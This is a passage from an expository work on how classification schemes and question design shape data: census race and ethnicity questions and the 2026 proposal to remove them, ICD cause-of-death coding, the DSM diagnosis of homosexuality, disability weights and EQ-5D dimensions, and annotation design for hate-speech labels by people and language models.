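The evidence on the size of the effect favours Starr and Pao. The American Community Survey, a large yearly survey by the same bureau, adopted the new question design in 2020. Its multiracial share rose from about 3% in 2019 to more than 12% in 2021, far too fast for births, deaths and migration to explain. Some people may have started to describe themselves differently, but it is very unlikely that so many did so just as the form changed. A bridge study that coded the same 2020 forms under the 2010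 rules would directly estimate the effect of coding, though it could not remove the effect of the added write-in lines.

The change also affected the count of white Americans. The number counted as white alone fell from 223.6 million to 204.3 million, a widely reported drop of 19 million. The number counted as white alone or in combination with another race rose from about 231 million to 235 million. Part of the apparent decline came from people who had ticked only "White" but were no longer counted as white alone.

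Value data also pass through this stage. In Freedman and colleagues' kidney study, for example, how the researchers grouped open answers helped decide which attributes reached the top three. A respondent who writes "save the child, she has more life ahead of her" might count as favouring youth, life expectancy or both, depending on the code list. If researchers keep only the codes, nobody can revisit that decision. Keeping the original answers and coding a sample of them under a second list would show how much the result depends on the list used.

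### "Some Other Race" and the combined question

The "Some Other Race" category, meant for people who fit none of the named races, had been growing for decades. In 2010, 37% of Hispanic respondents were counted only as "Some Other Race", and they made up about 97% of the people counted that way. Many of them evidently saw "Hispanic or Latino" as their answer to the race question, but the bureau asked about it separately and didn't list it as a race.

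A large residual category is a useful warning that a scheme does not fit the people it describes, but it also limits how the data can be used. Michigan Public's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026) reports that the growth of "Some Other Race" among Latinos has made anti-discrimination laws harder to enforce.

A residual category does not reveal every problem with a list, however, because most people settle for a tolerable answer when the list has one. The 1997 standard defined people with origins in the Middle East and North Africa as white. Some of them chose "Some Other Race", but most ticked "White", so the residual category gave little idea of how many would have preferred another answer. Similarly, in the Pew experiment on the 2008 election, few of the people who heard the list gave an answer outside it.

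The bureau spent years testing alternatives. An experiment alongside the 2010 census, which Census Counts describes, used nearly half a million experimental forms. The larger 2015 National Content Test went to a nationally representative sample of about 1.2 million housing units. The bureau randomly assigned households to different versions of the questions, which varied in several ways:

- Some households received separate questions on Hispanic origin and race, and others a single combined question. One combined version had write-in lines for details, and another had checkboxes for specific groups such as German or Mexican.
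- Some versions had a "Middle Eastern or North African" box and others did not.
- The bureau also varied the instruction, comparing "mark one or more" with "mark all that apply", and the terms used for race and ethnicity.

Interviewers then phoned some of the households and asked the people in them in more detail how they identified, so the bureau could check which version came closest to those fuller answers.

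The combined question sharply reduced the use of "Some Other Race", because Latinos could now tick "Hispanic or Latino" without also choosing a race. According to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, the bureau's research showed that people also gave more detailed answers and skipped the question less often. Most people of Middle Eastern or North African origin chose the new box when it was offered, and far fewer ticked "White". Because people were randomly assigned to versions of the question, differences between the groups do not explain these results. The bureau recommended the combined question with detailed checkboxes and the new box.

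This is stronger evidence than a comparison of two censuses can provide, but having fewer people in the residual category doesn't necessarily mean the data are better. Michigan Public notes that some researchers worry a combined question blurs race and ethnicity and makes the statistics on Afro-Latinos less detailed. A Black Dominican who has to answer two separate questions would typically appear as Hispanic and Black, but can tick only "Hispanic or Latino" on a combined one. If 30% of such people did so, the count of Afro-Latinos would fall by 30% with no change in the population. A developer who merges two questions about values, such as honesty and kindness, takes a similar risk.

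The first Trump administration stalled the revision, so the 2020 census kept the separate questions. The Biden administration revived it, and in March 2024 OMB adopted a new standard. Federal agencies would ask one question, "What is your race and/or ethnicity?", and let people mark all that apply. The minimum list has seven categories, with "Hispanic or Latino" and "Middle Eastern or North African" alongside white, Black, Asian, American Indian or Alaska Native, and Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander.

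### From a new question to no question

The bureau had planned to introduce the new question in the 2027 American Community Survey. The Census Project's *Follow-up FRN on the ACS and Puerto Rico Community Survey* (2026) reports that a December 2025 notice included the plan, but the follow-up notice in May 2026 did not mention it. Talking Points Memo's *Census Bureau Quietly Scraps Plan for Improved Data Collection* (2026) explains the omission by citing a supplement dated 11 May, in which the bureau wrote that it would use the 1997 standards. According to Michigan Public, the bureau cited OMB's decision to give agencies more time to plan. The bureau's 2026 field test for the next census also used the race and ethnicity questions from 2020.

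In September the bureau proposed a rule that would remove race and ethnicity questions from the 2030 census. The rule would also prohibit a question on sexual orientation. A separate part would exclude noncitizens without green cards from the count used to divide seats in Congress among the states.

The Census Bureau's proposed rule, *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026), argues that the only constitutional purpose of the census is to apportion seats in the House of Representatives, and that the count for that purpose "should be colorblind". It calls race an "immaterial" characteristic and claims that asking about it can only distort the count. The government also expects that dropping the questions on race would protect the core data and promote efficiency. According to Contreras, the bureau says that a shorter form might encourage more people to respond and that existing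 government records reduce the need to ask. The American Community Survey and other surveys could still include the questions.

Some supporters of the administration object to racial classification more broadly. In a document quoted by Talking Points Memo, the Center for Renewing America, a think tank founded by OMB director Russell Vought, calls the federal categories the foundation of "state-sanctioned racism" and argues that finer categories generate more grievances. Behind the rhetoric is a serious claim that an official list of categories helps create the divisions it records and gives people a reason to act on them.

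The government is right that apportionment does not require race data, since the formula uses only each state's total population. The objections concern the census's other uses. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties organisation, argues that the proposal would remove data needed to enforce the Voting Rights Act. MALDEF (2026), a Latino legal organisation, expects the changes to worsen the undercount of Latinos and make them less visible. In Axios' *Trump's census plan could reshape voting maps, eliminate race questions*, Terri Ann Lowenthal, a former congressional staff director for census oversight, argues that the American Community Survey is not fine-grained enough to replace the census in civil rights enforcement.

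Researchers worry most about losing a benchmark. Hands Off Our Census (2026), a consortium that opposes the rule, notes that nearly every other survey is weighted to census counts. Suppose a group makes up 20% of the population but only 10% of a survey's respondents, and that 80% of the group and 40% of everyone else support a policy. The raw result is 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 40% = 44%. A pollster who knows the group's true share can correct this to 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 40% = 48%. Without a reliable count, the pollster would not know a correction is needed. The American Community Survey is itself weighted to census-based population figures, so keeping the questions there would not fully solve the problem.

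Civil rights advocates told Contreras that using records would give the government more power to decide people's race and would lead to inaccurate data. Using records would bring back some of the discretion that enumerators had before 1960. The bureau has not explained how it would produce detailed racial counts without asking people their race, or whether records would replace people's own answers in 2030.

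The argument about response rates is harder to assess. A shorter form may well help, but the same proposal raises the possibility of adding a question on citizenship or legal status. According to Michigan Public, the bureau's own research indicates that a citizenship question would probably make the count less accurate. Overall, the proposal could easily reduce participation.

The public comment period closed on 2 November 2026, after an extension. The Census Project's *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors* (2026) counts nearly 150,000 comments, most of them opposed. The supporters included 45 House Republicans, and the opponents included 153 House Democrats. People who write to a federal agency are not a random sample, so these numbers are weak evidence of public opinion. In early December the rule was still a proposal, and lawsuits are likely if the bureau adopts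 it. The bureau must send Congress the topics for the 2030 census by 1 April 2027 and the exact questions a year later.

The differences measured by the race and ethnicity questions would remain if the census stopped asking them. Talking Points Memo gives the example of food assistance, where race data showed that fewer Black and Latino people were receiving benefits than their eligibility would suggest. Suppose 600 of 1,000 eligible people in one group receive a benefit, along with 7,200 of 9,000 eligible people in the rest of the population. The rates are 60% and 80%. If nobody records the group, only the overall rate of 78% can be calculated, so the 20-point gap remains but can't be measured.

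The colourblind argument is easier to judge if we separate using a category to decide how to treat people from using it to check how they have been treated. Most respondents in Bigman and Gray's studies wanted self-driving cars to ignore gender, which is a reason to keep gender out of the rule for choosing whom to spare. But an inspector checking whether the cars ignored gender would need to record the gender of the people they hit.

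## Medical classification and the valuation of health states

No study has yet coded the same census forms under the old and new rules. Death statisticians routinely carry out such studies when their classification changes. In a medical survey that used pairwise comparisons, researchers added a few words to some descriptions, and the fitted weights rose as much as sixfold.

### One cause for each death

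Countries code deaths with the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), a list that the World Health Organization maintains. The ninth revision has about 5,000 categories. The tenth, which the United States adopted for deaths from 1999, has about 8,000.

A doctor who certifies a death often writes down several conditions. Part I of the certificate is for the chain of events, starting with the immediate cause and working backwards, for example respiratory failure due to pneumonia due to a stroke. Part II is for other conditions that contributed. The main statistics count only the underlying cause (the stroke, in this example), which the ICD defines as the disease or injury that "initiated the train of morbid events leading directly to death".

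Coders normally take the lowest line the doctor filled in under Part I on the death certificate as the underlying cause of death. But doctors sometimes write the causal chain in reverse, or enter only "cardiac arrest", so the ICD has further rules for choosing a more informative condition. Each death is then counted once, and the totals don't show what else the person had. As in a forced-choice question, coders must select one condition even when several would be reasonable choices.

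In Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, the bridge study covers deaths from 1996. Coders had already classified them under the ninth revision, and the team classified them again under the tenth. The preliminary results cover 1,852,671 deaths, or 80% of the year's total. For each cause, the team calculated a comparability ratio:

ratio = deaths assigned to the cause under the tenth revision / deaths assigned to it under the ninth

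The ratio for influenza and pneumonia was 0.698, so a net of about 30% of these deaths moved to other causes. Pneumonia often follows another illness, and the tenth revision has a broader rule for this. If pneumonia is an obvious consequence of another condition on the certificate, such as a stroke or cancer, coders now record that condition as the cause of death.

The ratio for Alzheimer's disease was 1.554. Under the ninth revision, coders needed a definitive diagnosis and classified phrases such as "Alzheimer's-type dementia" separately, as presenile dementia. Under the tenth, any mention of Alzheimer's counts. About 95% of the additional deaths would previously have been coded as presenile dementia.

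These ratios matter when drawing a trend line across the change. If 100 people per million died of influenza and pneumonia in 1998 and 70 did in 1999, the rate would appear to have fallen by 30%. CDC, the federal public health agency, recommends first multiplying the 1998 rate by the ratio, which gives 69.8 and removes the apparent fall. Without this adjustment, a constant Alzheimer's rate of 100 would appear to rise to about 155.

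The correction works less well when the records change. Between 1996 and 1998, deaths coded as presenile dementia rose from 11,877 to 15,672, while those coded as Alzheimer's disease rose only from 21,397 to 22,725. Nearly all the deaths in both groups count as Alzheimer's under the tenth revision, so the ratio for 1998 would be about (22,725 + 15,672) / 22,725 = 1.69. Applying the 1996 ratio to 1998 would leave a false increase of about 9% in the trend. Anderson and colleagues thought the ratio could reach 1.8 or 1.9 by 1999. The CDC also warns against applying the national ratios to separate age, race or sex groups, because the mix of causes differs between them.

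A ratio near 1 can also hide movement in both directions. The ratio for all cancers was 1.007, although many deaths moved into that group from pneumonia and others moved out. Rules for coding missing details also affect the counts. Deaths attributed to motor vehicle accidents fell by 15% under the tenth revision, because coders could no longer assume that a vehicle accident on a road involved a motor vehicle if the certificate did not specify one.

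The preliminary sample left out many certificates that the coding software could not process. *Documentation for the Public Use Multiple Cause of Death File*, by Miniño and Anderson, describes a later file that largely fills this gap, since only 0.9% of its 2.3 million records lack codes from the tenth revision. The work was possible because the agency had kept what the doctors reported as well as the final code.

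### The diagnosis of homosexuality

A psychiatric diagnosis can change how others treat a person. The American Psychiatric Association publishes its diagnoses in the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, or DSM. The first edition, published in 1952, classified homosexuality as a "sociopathic personality disturbance", and the second, published in 1968, classified it as a "sexual deviation" (Drescher 2015, *Out of DSM*).

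Psychiatrists had drawn their conclusions about homosexuality mainly from gay people who came to them for treatment, and some theories rested on studies of prisoners. In the late 1950s, the psychologist Evelyn Hooker compared 30 gay men with 30 heterosexual men, none of them psychiatric patients. The gay men's psychological tests showed no more signs of disturbance than the heterosexual men's. American psychiatry mostly ignored such research until activists, who saw the diagnosis as a major source of stigma, disrupted the American Psychiatric Association's annual meetings in 1970 and 1971.

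The association then held panels with gay speakers and reviewed the diagnosis. Robert Spitzer, who chaired the review subcommittee, concluded that mental disorders regularly caused distress or generally impaired social functioning, but that homosexuality did not. In December 1973, the trustees voted to remove the diagnosis. Psychoanalysts who opposed the decision petitioned for a referendum, and in 1974, 58% of the 10,000 members who voted supported the trustees.

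The manual still included a related new diagnosis, "sexual orientation disturbance", for people who were distressed by their same-sex attractions and wanted to change. The third edition replaced it with "ego-dystonic homosexuality", which the association removed in 1987. According to *Proposed declassification of disease categories related to sexual orientation*, this idea arose from efforts to build consensus for the original removal. It entered the tenth revision of the ICD, approved in 1990, after the American manual had abandoned it.

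The philosopher Ian Hacking argued that people respond to being classified, and that their responses can change the classification. In *Making Up People*, an essay in the London Review of Books, he calls this the looping effect. One example is multiple personality, which a few psychiatrists began to diagnose around 1970. Patients at first had two or three personalities, but within a decade they averaged 17, and having many personalities became an expected symptom. *Capricious Kinds* (Laimann, 2020) divides the process into two phases. People first change in response to a label, and the label may then no longer fit them.

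Hacking describes homosexuality as the famous case of resistance, in which the people classified took back control of their classification. The events of 1973 support that description but fit Laimann's two phases less well. Hooker's results suggest that the old diagnosis had always been wrong about many gay men, rather than that gay men had changed. Gay men responded to the label mainly by challenging the experts who applied it.

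In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star argue that every classification brings some points of view forward and hides others, and that people stop noticing this once forms and budgets depend on it. One of their cases is a list of nursing tasks. Hospital records had left out much of what nurses did, so managers had no figures for it. Listing the tasks made the work visible, but also made nurses easier to monitor. The category "sexual orientation disturbance" similarly left out the source of a patient's distress, recording the distress as a disorder even if it came from other people's hostility.

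Some revisions follow better evidence, so these arguments do not show that categories are arbitrary. The ninth revision of the ICD came into use in 1979, before doctors had identified AIDS, and its coding rules accepted only a few cancers as consequences of HIV infection, whereas the tenth revision accepts any cancer. *The removal of pluto from the class of planets* describes how protests, rather than a single discovery, started the debate over classifying homosexuality, but also how psychiatrists then argued over the evidence in journals and at conferences for three years.

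Evidence alone could not settle whether homosexuality was a disorder. Alfred Kinsey's surveys found homosexual activity among 37% of men, but a condition can be common and still be a disorder. Hooker's study was more relevant because it tested whether gay men were more disturbed than other men. Its result counts against the diagnosis only if a disorder must involve distress or impairment. Spitzer's group worked out that definition during the same review.

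It is more useful to ask whether psychiatrists applied their definition consistently. The removal was more consistent with that definition than the replacement categories were. Drescher reports that critics asked whether people unhappy about their height should also count as mentally ill, and that psychiatrists came to see the replacements as political compromises that did not meet the manual's definition.

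### Judging which of two people is healthier

The Global Burden of Disease study estimates how much health people lose to different diseases. It counts years of life lost to early death and adds "years lived with disability". Researchers calculate the second figure by multiplying the number of people living with a condition by its *disability weight*, which runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state equivalent to death. If 1,000 people live for a year with a condition whose weight is 0.2, the study counts a loss of 200 years.

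A panel of health experts provided the weights for the 1996 version. For the 2010 version, researchers surveyed 30,230 people in 167 countries, mostly members of the public. Respondents read brief, non-technical descriptions of two hypothetical people and had to choose which one was healthier. The analysts scored each condition with the same kind of model as the Moral Machine voting system, so the estimated size of a health difference depends on how strongly respondents agreed about which person was healthier.

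These scores show which conditions are worse, but not where any of them lies between full health and death. Answers to a second type of question place them on that scale. Respondents compare a programme that saves 1,000 people from a rapidly fatal illness with one that saves a larger number from a lifelong but non-fatal condition. If they think preventing 5,000 cases of the condition is as beneficial as preventing 1,000 deaths, the condition's weight is 1,000 / 5,000 = 0.2.

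These questions worked badly in a later European survey. *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people* (Haagsma, Maertens de Noordhout and colleagues, 2015) varied the number of non-fatal cases from 1,500 to 10,000, which should have greatly changed how attractive the second programme was. But the share choosing it rose by only 12 percentage points among the least educated respondents and 19 among the most educated, which suggests that many people answered at random. The study behind the 2013 weights therefore reused the answers to these questions from the 2010 web survey, whose participants were self-selected and 93% of whom had higher education. This much narrower group determined how the conditions compare with death, although about 60,000 people's choices were used to rank them.

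### A longer description of deafness

Some of the 2010 descriptions left out important effects of a condition. In Salomon, Haagsma and colleagues (2015), in *Disability weights for the Global Burden of Disease 2013 study*, researchers revised the descriptions of 30 states and used new respondents in Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden to value them. The revised descriptions of severe hearing loss mentioned difficulty in communicating and relating to other people. Those of spinal cord lesions mentioned incontinence. The largest changes were:

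| Health state | Weight in 2010 | Weight in 2013 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete hearing loss | 0.033 | 0.215 | 6.5 times as high |
| Spinal cord lesion below the neck, treated | 0.047 | 0.296 | 6.3 times as high |
| Spinal cord lesion at neck level, treated | 0.369 | 0.589 | 1.6 times as high |

A year of complete hearing loss counts as losing about 12 days of full health under the old weight and about 78 days under the new one. In the 2013 list, complete hearing loss has a higher weight than blindness (0.187). With the old hearing weight, blindness would have counted for more than five times as much as complete hearing loss. A few added words could therefore have changed the priorities of a health ministry using these figures.

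Salomon and colleagues attribute the increases to effects that the earlier descriptions left out, and conclude that answers can be highly sensitive to details of the wording. The respondents had also changed, but the weights for the 185 states with unchanged descriptions moved little. The old and new weights for these states had a correlation of 0.992. More than half moved by less than 0.01, and none moved by more than 0.13, which is smaller than every increase in the table.

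This comparison makes the effect of the new respondents look too small, because the weights for the unchanged states combine answers from both surveys, while those for the revised states come only from the European respondents. Haagsma and colleagues calculated weights from the European answers alone, which allows a fairer test. Of the 172 states with unchanged descriptions, 82% had new weights within the uncertainty range of their 2010 weights, but one state's weight changed by 0.185.

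The European weight for the treated lesion below the neck rose by 0.251 to 0.298, a much larger change than in any unrevised state. The weight for complete hearing loss rose by 0.182, which is similar to the largest unrevised change but much more unusual for a weight that started so low. Controlled asthma had one of the largest relative changes among the unrevised states, and its weight only about doubled. The evidence is weaker for the lesion at neck level, because its European weight rose by 0.151 and some unrevised states changed by as much.

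The European survey also included the original descriptions of the revised states and assigned descriptions to respondents at random. This is the right design for separating the effect of wording from the effect of who responded, since the same population judged both versions. However, the table compares the new versions' weights with those published for 2010, so the increases may partly reflect the new sample.

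Most respondents apparently had not imagined a deaf person's isolation before it was mentioned. If they had, mentioning it should have changed little. Gregory and colleagues warned about this kind of oversight.

The higher weight is not necessarily right, because spelling out a consequence may also make people give it too much weight. The description presents isolation as a typical effect of deafness, but some deaf people have full social lives. The survey's designers wanted to measure loss of health rather than the broader loss of wellbeing, so including isolation makes sense if it is part of a person's health, but less sense if it depends mainly on whether other people can sign.

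Asking people who live with a condition provides another check. *Disability weights based on patient-reported data from a multinational injury cohort* derived weights from injured patients' reports. These weights were higher than the 2013 weights for 22 types of injury, but lower for spinal cord lesions at neck level. Patients with these lesions may have adapted in ways that the public did not imagine. The two methods also differ in other respects, so the comparison does not show which weight is correct.

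Many wording changes had little effect. Minor revisions to the description of mild depression, for example, changed its weight only slightly. Some respondents heard that both people's conditions would last for life and others that they would last a week, and the two groups' results for 108 states had a correlation of 0.981. This similarity is partly to be expected, because the two people in each pair always had the same duration.

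Naming the cause of a condition may matter more when the cause carries a stigma. *Disability weights for environmental noise-related health states* found similar weights for disturbed sleep (0.009) and sleep disturbed by environmental noise (0.010). The designers of the main surveys usually left out causes and disease names, but they mentioned drug use when describing drug dependence. Salomon and colleagues suspect that mentioning drug use partly explains why the weights for drug dependence are higher than in other studies.

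Leaving out disease names can also lead to odd results. Profound intellectual disability has a weight of 0.200, below the 0.272 for severe back pain without leg pain. Haagsma and colleagues suggest that respondents might have judged the disability differently if they had seen its name. The word "healthier" may also matter, since someone can have a severe disability without being ill.

### The EQ-5D and added dimensions

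The descriptions in the Global Burden of Disease surveys can cover different effects for different conditions, whereas the EQ-5D questionnaire describes every patient on the same five dimensions: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The older version has three levels for each dimension, from no problems to extreme problems, so it can describe 3⁵ = 243 states. For example, the code 11121 means moderate pain or discomfort and no other problems.

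Researchers assign each health state a value, with full health at 1, being dead at 0 and states worse than being dead below 0. In one method, the *time trade-off*, a respondent compares ten years in the state with a shorter life in full health, and the researcher varies the length of the shorter life until the two seem equally good. If seven healthy years match ten years in the state, its value is 0.7. Health economists multiply these values by the time spent in each state to get quality-adjusted life years, which help bodies such as England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence decide whether a treatment is worth its cost.

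The list has no dimension for sight, hearing or tiredness. In Yang, Rowen and colleagues (2015), in *An Exploratory Study to Test the Impact on Three “Bolt-On” Items*, researchers tested what happens when they add one. They interviewed 300 people in South Yorkshire and randomly divided them into four groups of 75. One group valued ordinary EQ-5D states. Each of the others valued states with one extra dimension, set at no problems, some problems or extreme problems. The average values for vision and hearing were:

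| State described | Mild (11121) | Moderate (22222) | Severe (22233) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five dimensions only | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Plus no vision problems | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Plus extreme vision problems | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| Plus no hearing problems | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Plus extreme hearing problems | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.36 |

Saying that a person had no vision problems barely changed the values, so respondents probably assume good sight when a description doesn't mention it. That assumption is reasonable for most patients, but not for someone with an eye disease. Suppose a treatment restores a blind person's sight for ten years and leaves the answers on the five dimensions at 11121. The ordinary questionnaire would record no benefit. With the vision dimension, the gain would be 10 × (0.94 − 0.69) = 2.5 quality-adjusted life years.

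This example probably exaggerates the problem, because many blind people would report difficulty with usual activities, so the standard questionnaire would capture part of the loss. Adding a vision dimension could then count some of that difficulty twice. Yang and colleagues point out that adding a dimension might not change the values, either because the problem matters little or because the existing dimensions already cover it.

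The effect of extreme vision problems also depends on the person's other problems. Extreme vision problems lowered the value by 0.25 in the mild state, 0.12 in the moderate state and 0.09 in the severe state, although the last difference could easily be due to chance. A model that gives vision a single fixed weight would subtract the same amount each time, so it would understate the effect on people who are otherwise fairly healthy or overstate it for those already very ill.

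The value of the moderate state rose from 0.71 to 0.80 when its description added that the person had no hearing problems, which is harder to explain. Respondents may have treated this as good news, or those who saw only the five dimensions may have imagined that someone with moderate problems in all of them also heard poorly. The rise may also be due to chance, because it was only just statistically significant (P = 0.04) and the team made 27 such comparisons. One or two would probably reach that threshold even if the extra dimensions had no effect. The large drops for extreme problems in the mild state are more reliable, with P below 0.01 for all three dimensions.

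Including every relevant dimension would make the questionnaire hard to use. *Comparative performance of EQ-5D-5L bolt-ons in China and the Netherlands* describes an experimental toolbox of proposed additions, including vision, hearing, breathing, sleep, tiredness, self-confidence and cognition. With all seven added, the newer five-level version could describe 5¹², or about 244 million, states. Researchers can value a small sample of states and use a model to estimate the rest, but they need a larger sample if the effect of each dimension depends on the others. A longer list may also shift weight between broad areas of health, as happened when researchers split attributes in earlier experiments.

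Adding dimensions only where they are relevant keeps the questionnaire short but makes diseases harder to compare. *Measurement properties of the EQ-5D in populations* notes that economic evaluations could use the extra answers only after new valuation studies. Even then, a health service might value an eye treatment with a vision dimension and a treatment for depression without one. Both results would have the same unit, but a difference between them could reflect the choice of dimensions as well as the benefit to patients.

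## Labels for offensive text and the classifiers trained on them

The experiments on deafness and sight ended with a table of weights. Researchers studying abusive language have gone further by collecting labels through several versions of the labelling screen and training a separate *classifier* on each set of labels. Classifiers sort text into categories such as "hate speech", and online platforms use them to moderate what people post.

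### Five versions of one labelling task

In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) ran the first full test of this kind. They took 3,000 English-language tweets from an existing collection, including many that earlier labellers had disagreed on. They recruited 917 people in the United States through Prolific, a platform for paid online tasks, and randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the labelling task. Each person labelled up to 50 tweets, and each tweet received labels from three people in every version.

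All the labellers read the same definitions. Hate speech meant language that expresses hatred towards a group or aims to humiliate or insult its members. Offensive language meant language that is highly offensive but falls short of hate speech. Only the arrangement of the questions differed:

| Version | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| One screen: tick either label or both, or choose "neither" | 51.6% | 26.8% |
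| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Two rounds: all tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Two rounds: all tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. The highest share of tweets labelled as hate speech was a quarter above the lowest, although the tweets were the same.

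Swapping the order of the two screens mattered much less, changing the offensive share by 0.3 points and the hate speech share by 1.4 points. Kern and colleagues report the 1.4-point difference as statistically significant, but a simple calculation puts it at only about two standard errors, even assuming all the labels were independent.

### What reached the trained models

For each version, the team trained BERT, a small language model with about 110 million parameters, on the labels for 2,250 tweets and tested it on the other 750. They measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of labelled tweets that the model flags and the share of unlabelled tweets that it does not flag. On this measure, guessing scores 50%.

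On test labels pooled from all five versions, the models for offensive language scored between 77.2% (one screen) and 80.2% (two screens, offensive language first), and the models for hate speech scored between 68.1% and 70.4%. These gaps are small, and the one-screen model was at a disadvantage because four fifths of the test labels came from versions that collected each label separately.

Models trained and tested on labels from the same version of the screen scored no higher than models tested on labels from another version. They should have scored higher if they had learned patterns specific to the version they were trained on. Which version the test labels came from often made a clearer difference. For example, models for offensive language scored below average on labels from the single screen, while models for hate speech scored highest on them.

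The models' predictions provide better evidence that the screen mattered. Kern and colleagues compared them using a statistic that equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. For offensive language, the four models trained on labels from separate questions agreed with one another at 0.86 to 0.90, but with the one-screen model at only 0.68 to 0.75. Every model learned from a different group of labellers, so a change of labellers alone is unlikely to explain why only one model differed. For hate speech, the one-screen model agreed with the others about as well as they agreed among themselves, so the screen's design had a clear effect on predictions for only one of the two labels.

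A modest shift in labels can reverse a classifier's decision. Suppose 54% of labellers call a tweet offensive when they answer on a separate screen, but only 47% when they see both labels together. A classifier that flags anything above 50% would flag the tweet if trained on the first set of labels but not the second.

The experiment used American labellers, English tweets and small text classifiers, so it does not show that a different labelling screen would change the general values of a chat model.

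### Why the arrangement changes the labels

Kern and colleagues suggest two reasons for the low counts on the single screen. One is *satisficing*, survey researchers' term for settling on the first acceptable answer. The hate speech button came first, and a labeller who ticked it could move on without considering the offensive label. This explanation fits the results fairly well. Compared with the two-screen version that asked about hate speech first, the offensive share was 7.2 points lower, while the hate speech share was only 2.8 points lower.

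The other is *distinction bias*, the tendency to exaggerate the difference between two categories seen side by side. The instructions may have added to this. The definition of offensive language excluded hate speech, yet the tutorial showed tweets that contained both. Kern and colleagues wrote that they should have added a sixth version with the buttons reversed, to show how much their order mattered.

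The single screen also let people dismiss a tweet with one click on "neither", where the other versions required two answers of "no". An earlier experiment gives a better idea of how such savings affect the labels. Eckman, Beck and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Label Collection Through Social Science Insights*, had 1,007 people label 20 tweets each, and two of their designs asked a second question only after certain answers. The last column is the remainder:

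| Design | Answer that finished the tweet at once | Hate speech | Offensive only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick one of three categories | Any | 41.3% | 40.0% | 18.7% |
| Hate speech question first | "Yes" | 46.6% | 35.4% | 18.0% |
| Offensive language question first | "No" | 39.3% | 33.8% | 26.9% |

In both designs with a second question, labellers chose the answer that finished the tweet soonest more often than in the other designs. Survey respondents similarly learn to say "no" when "yes" brings follow-up questions. The order of the questions differed too, so the comparison can't prove that labellers were saving effort. Both kinds of design remain in use. For the dataset in *Counterspeech for Mitigating the Influence of Media Bias* (2025), labellers answer a question about hate speech only after calling a comment offensive, while *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech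 Moderation* (2026) uses a single choice between hate, offensive and neutral.

Fatigue may explain another pattern in Kern and colleagues' results. When labellers went through their tweets twice, they ticked each label less often if it came in the second round than if it came in the first. The team suspected boredom but did not test for it. Fatigue cannot be the full explanation, because even in the second round labellers marked a higher share of tweets as hate speech than in any version with one round.

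### The tweets that came before

A labeller's judgement also depends on what the labeller has just read. In the 2022 experiment, people labelled the same moderately hateful tweets as hate speech 51% of the time after milder tweets and 33% of the time after worse ones. This 18-point gap is more than twice as large as any difference between Kern and colleagues' five versions. Psychologists call this a contrast effect. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), one labeller reported that a run of highly subjective texts led to lower subjectivity scores for the texts that followed.

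In a 2024 study by Beck, Eckman and others, summarised in Beck's *Improving Annotation Quality* (2025), people became less likely to flag tweets as the task went on. The effect was statistically significant but small, and the design could not show whether people grew tired, became used to the language or changed their standards.

Showing the tweets in random order stops these effects from always falling on the same tweets, though it does not remove them. Random order is incompatible with active learning, in which the model chooses the texts to be labelled. If the model keeps choosing extreme texts, labellers will judge each one against an unusually extreme set.

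### Language models as labellers

Researchers increasingly use language models to label text, and the labels depend on the design of the task. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven models label the same 3,000 tweets under 12 designs. The designs varied in whether the prompt asked for the two labels together, whether it contained one tweet or six, and whether it requested a confidence score. Across the 84 combinations of model and design, the share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%.

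Repeating the same combination gave nearly the same labels, so a consistency check would not have revealed the problem. A pilot with people would not have revealed it either, because asking for both labels together lowered the share of tweets that people called offensive by 6.0 points, but raised the models' share by 2.7 points when the prompt asked about offensive language first. The models also differed from one another: putting six tweets in a prompt raised the hate speech share for three models and lowered it for four. Reiter and colleagues did not train classifiers on these labels, so it is unknown how far the differences would carry over.

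*Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) attributes much of this kind of instability to prompts that leave out clear instructions or the list of labels. That is unlikely to explain Reiter and colleagues' results, because their prompts always included definitions, examples and the permitted labels.

Changing a category's definition also changes the labels. In *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026) gave three models competing published definitions of the same concept. For hate speech, switching definitions changed 2.9–5.0% of the labels, while only paraphrasing a definition changed 1.4–2.2%. The change looks small because the models labelled very few texts hateful. One of them, Gemma 4 31B, found about 2 hateful texts out of 600 under one definition and about 17 under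 another, which would matter a great deal to a classifier learning from those examples. For news about protests, which the team chose partly for borderline cases, switching definitions changed 39.5–47.1% of the labels.

However, models do not always follow the definitions they are given. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) moved definitions between labels, so that "rally", for example, might be defined as a different kind of protest. On protest news, a small Mistral model followed the new definition for 11% of texts and the label's original meaning for 56%. Training on human labels made models keep more closely to the original meaning in all six combinations of model and dataset.

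The two results are compatible because Mamaev and colleagues' definitions were all plausible meanings of the word, while Mishra and colleagues' contradicted its usual meaning. A label's name seems to limit how much written instructions can change a model's use of it, although the two teams also used models of different sizes. A developer who gives "offensive" an unusual technical meaning might do better with a new word.

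### Differences between labellers

Who labels the text may matter more than what the labelling screen looks like. Beck reviews evidence that non-native English speakers label fewer English tweets as hateful, and that conservatives are more likely to flag African American English as toxic and less likely to flag racist language.

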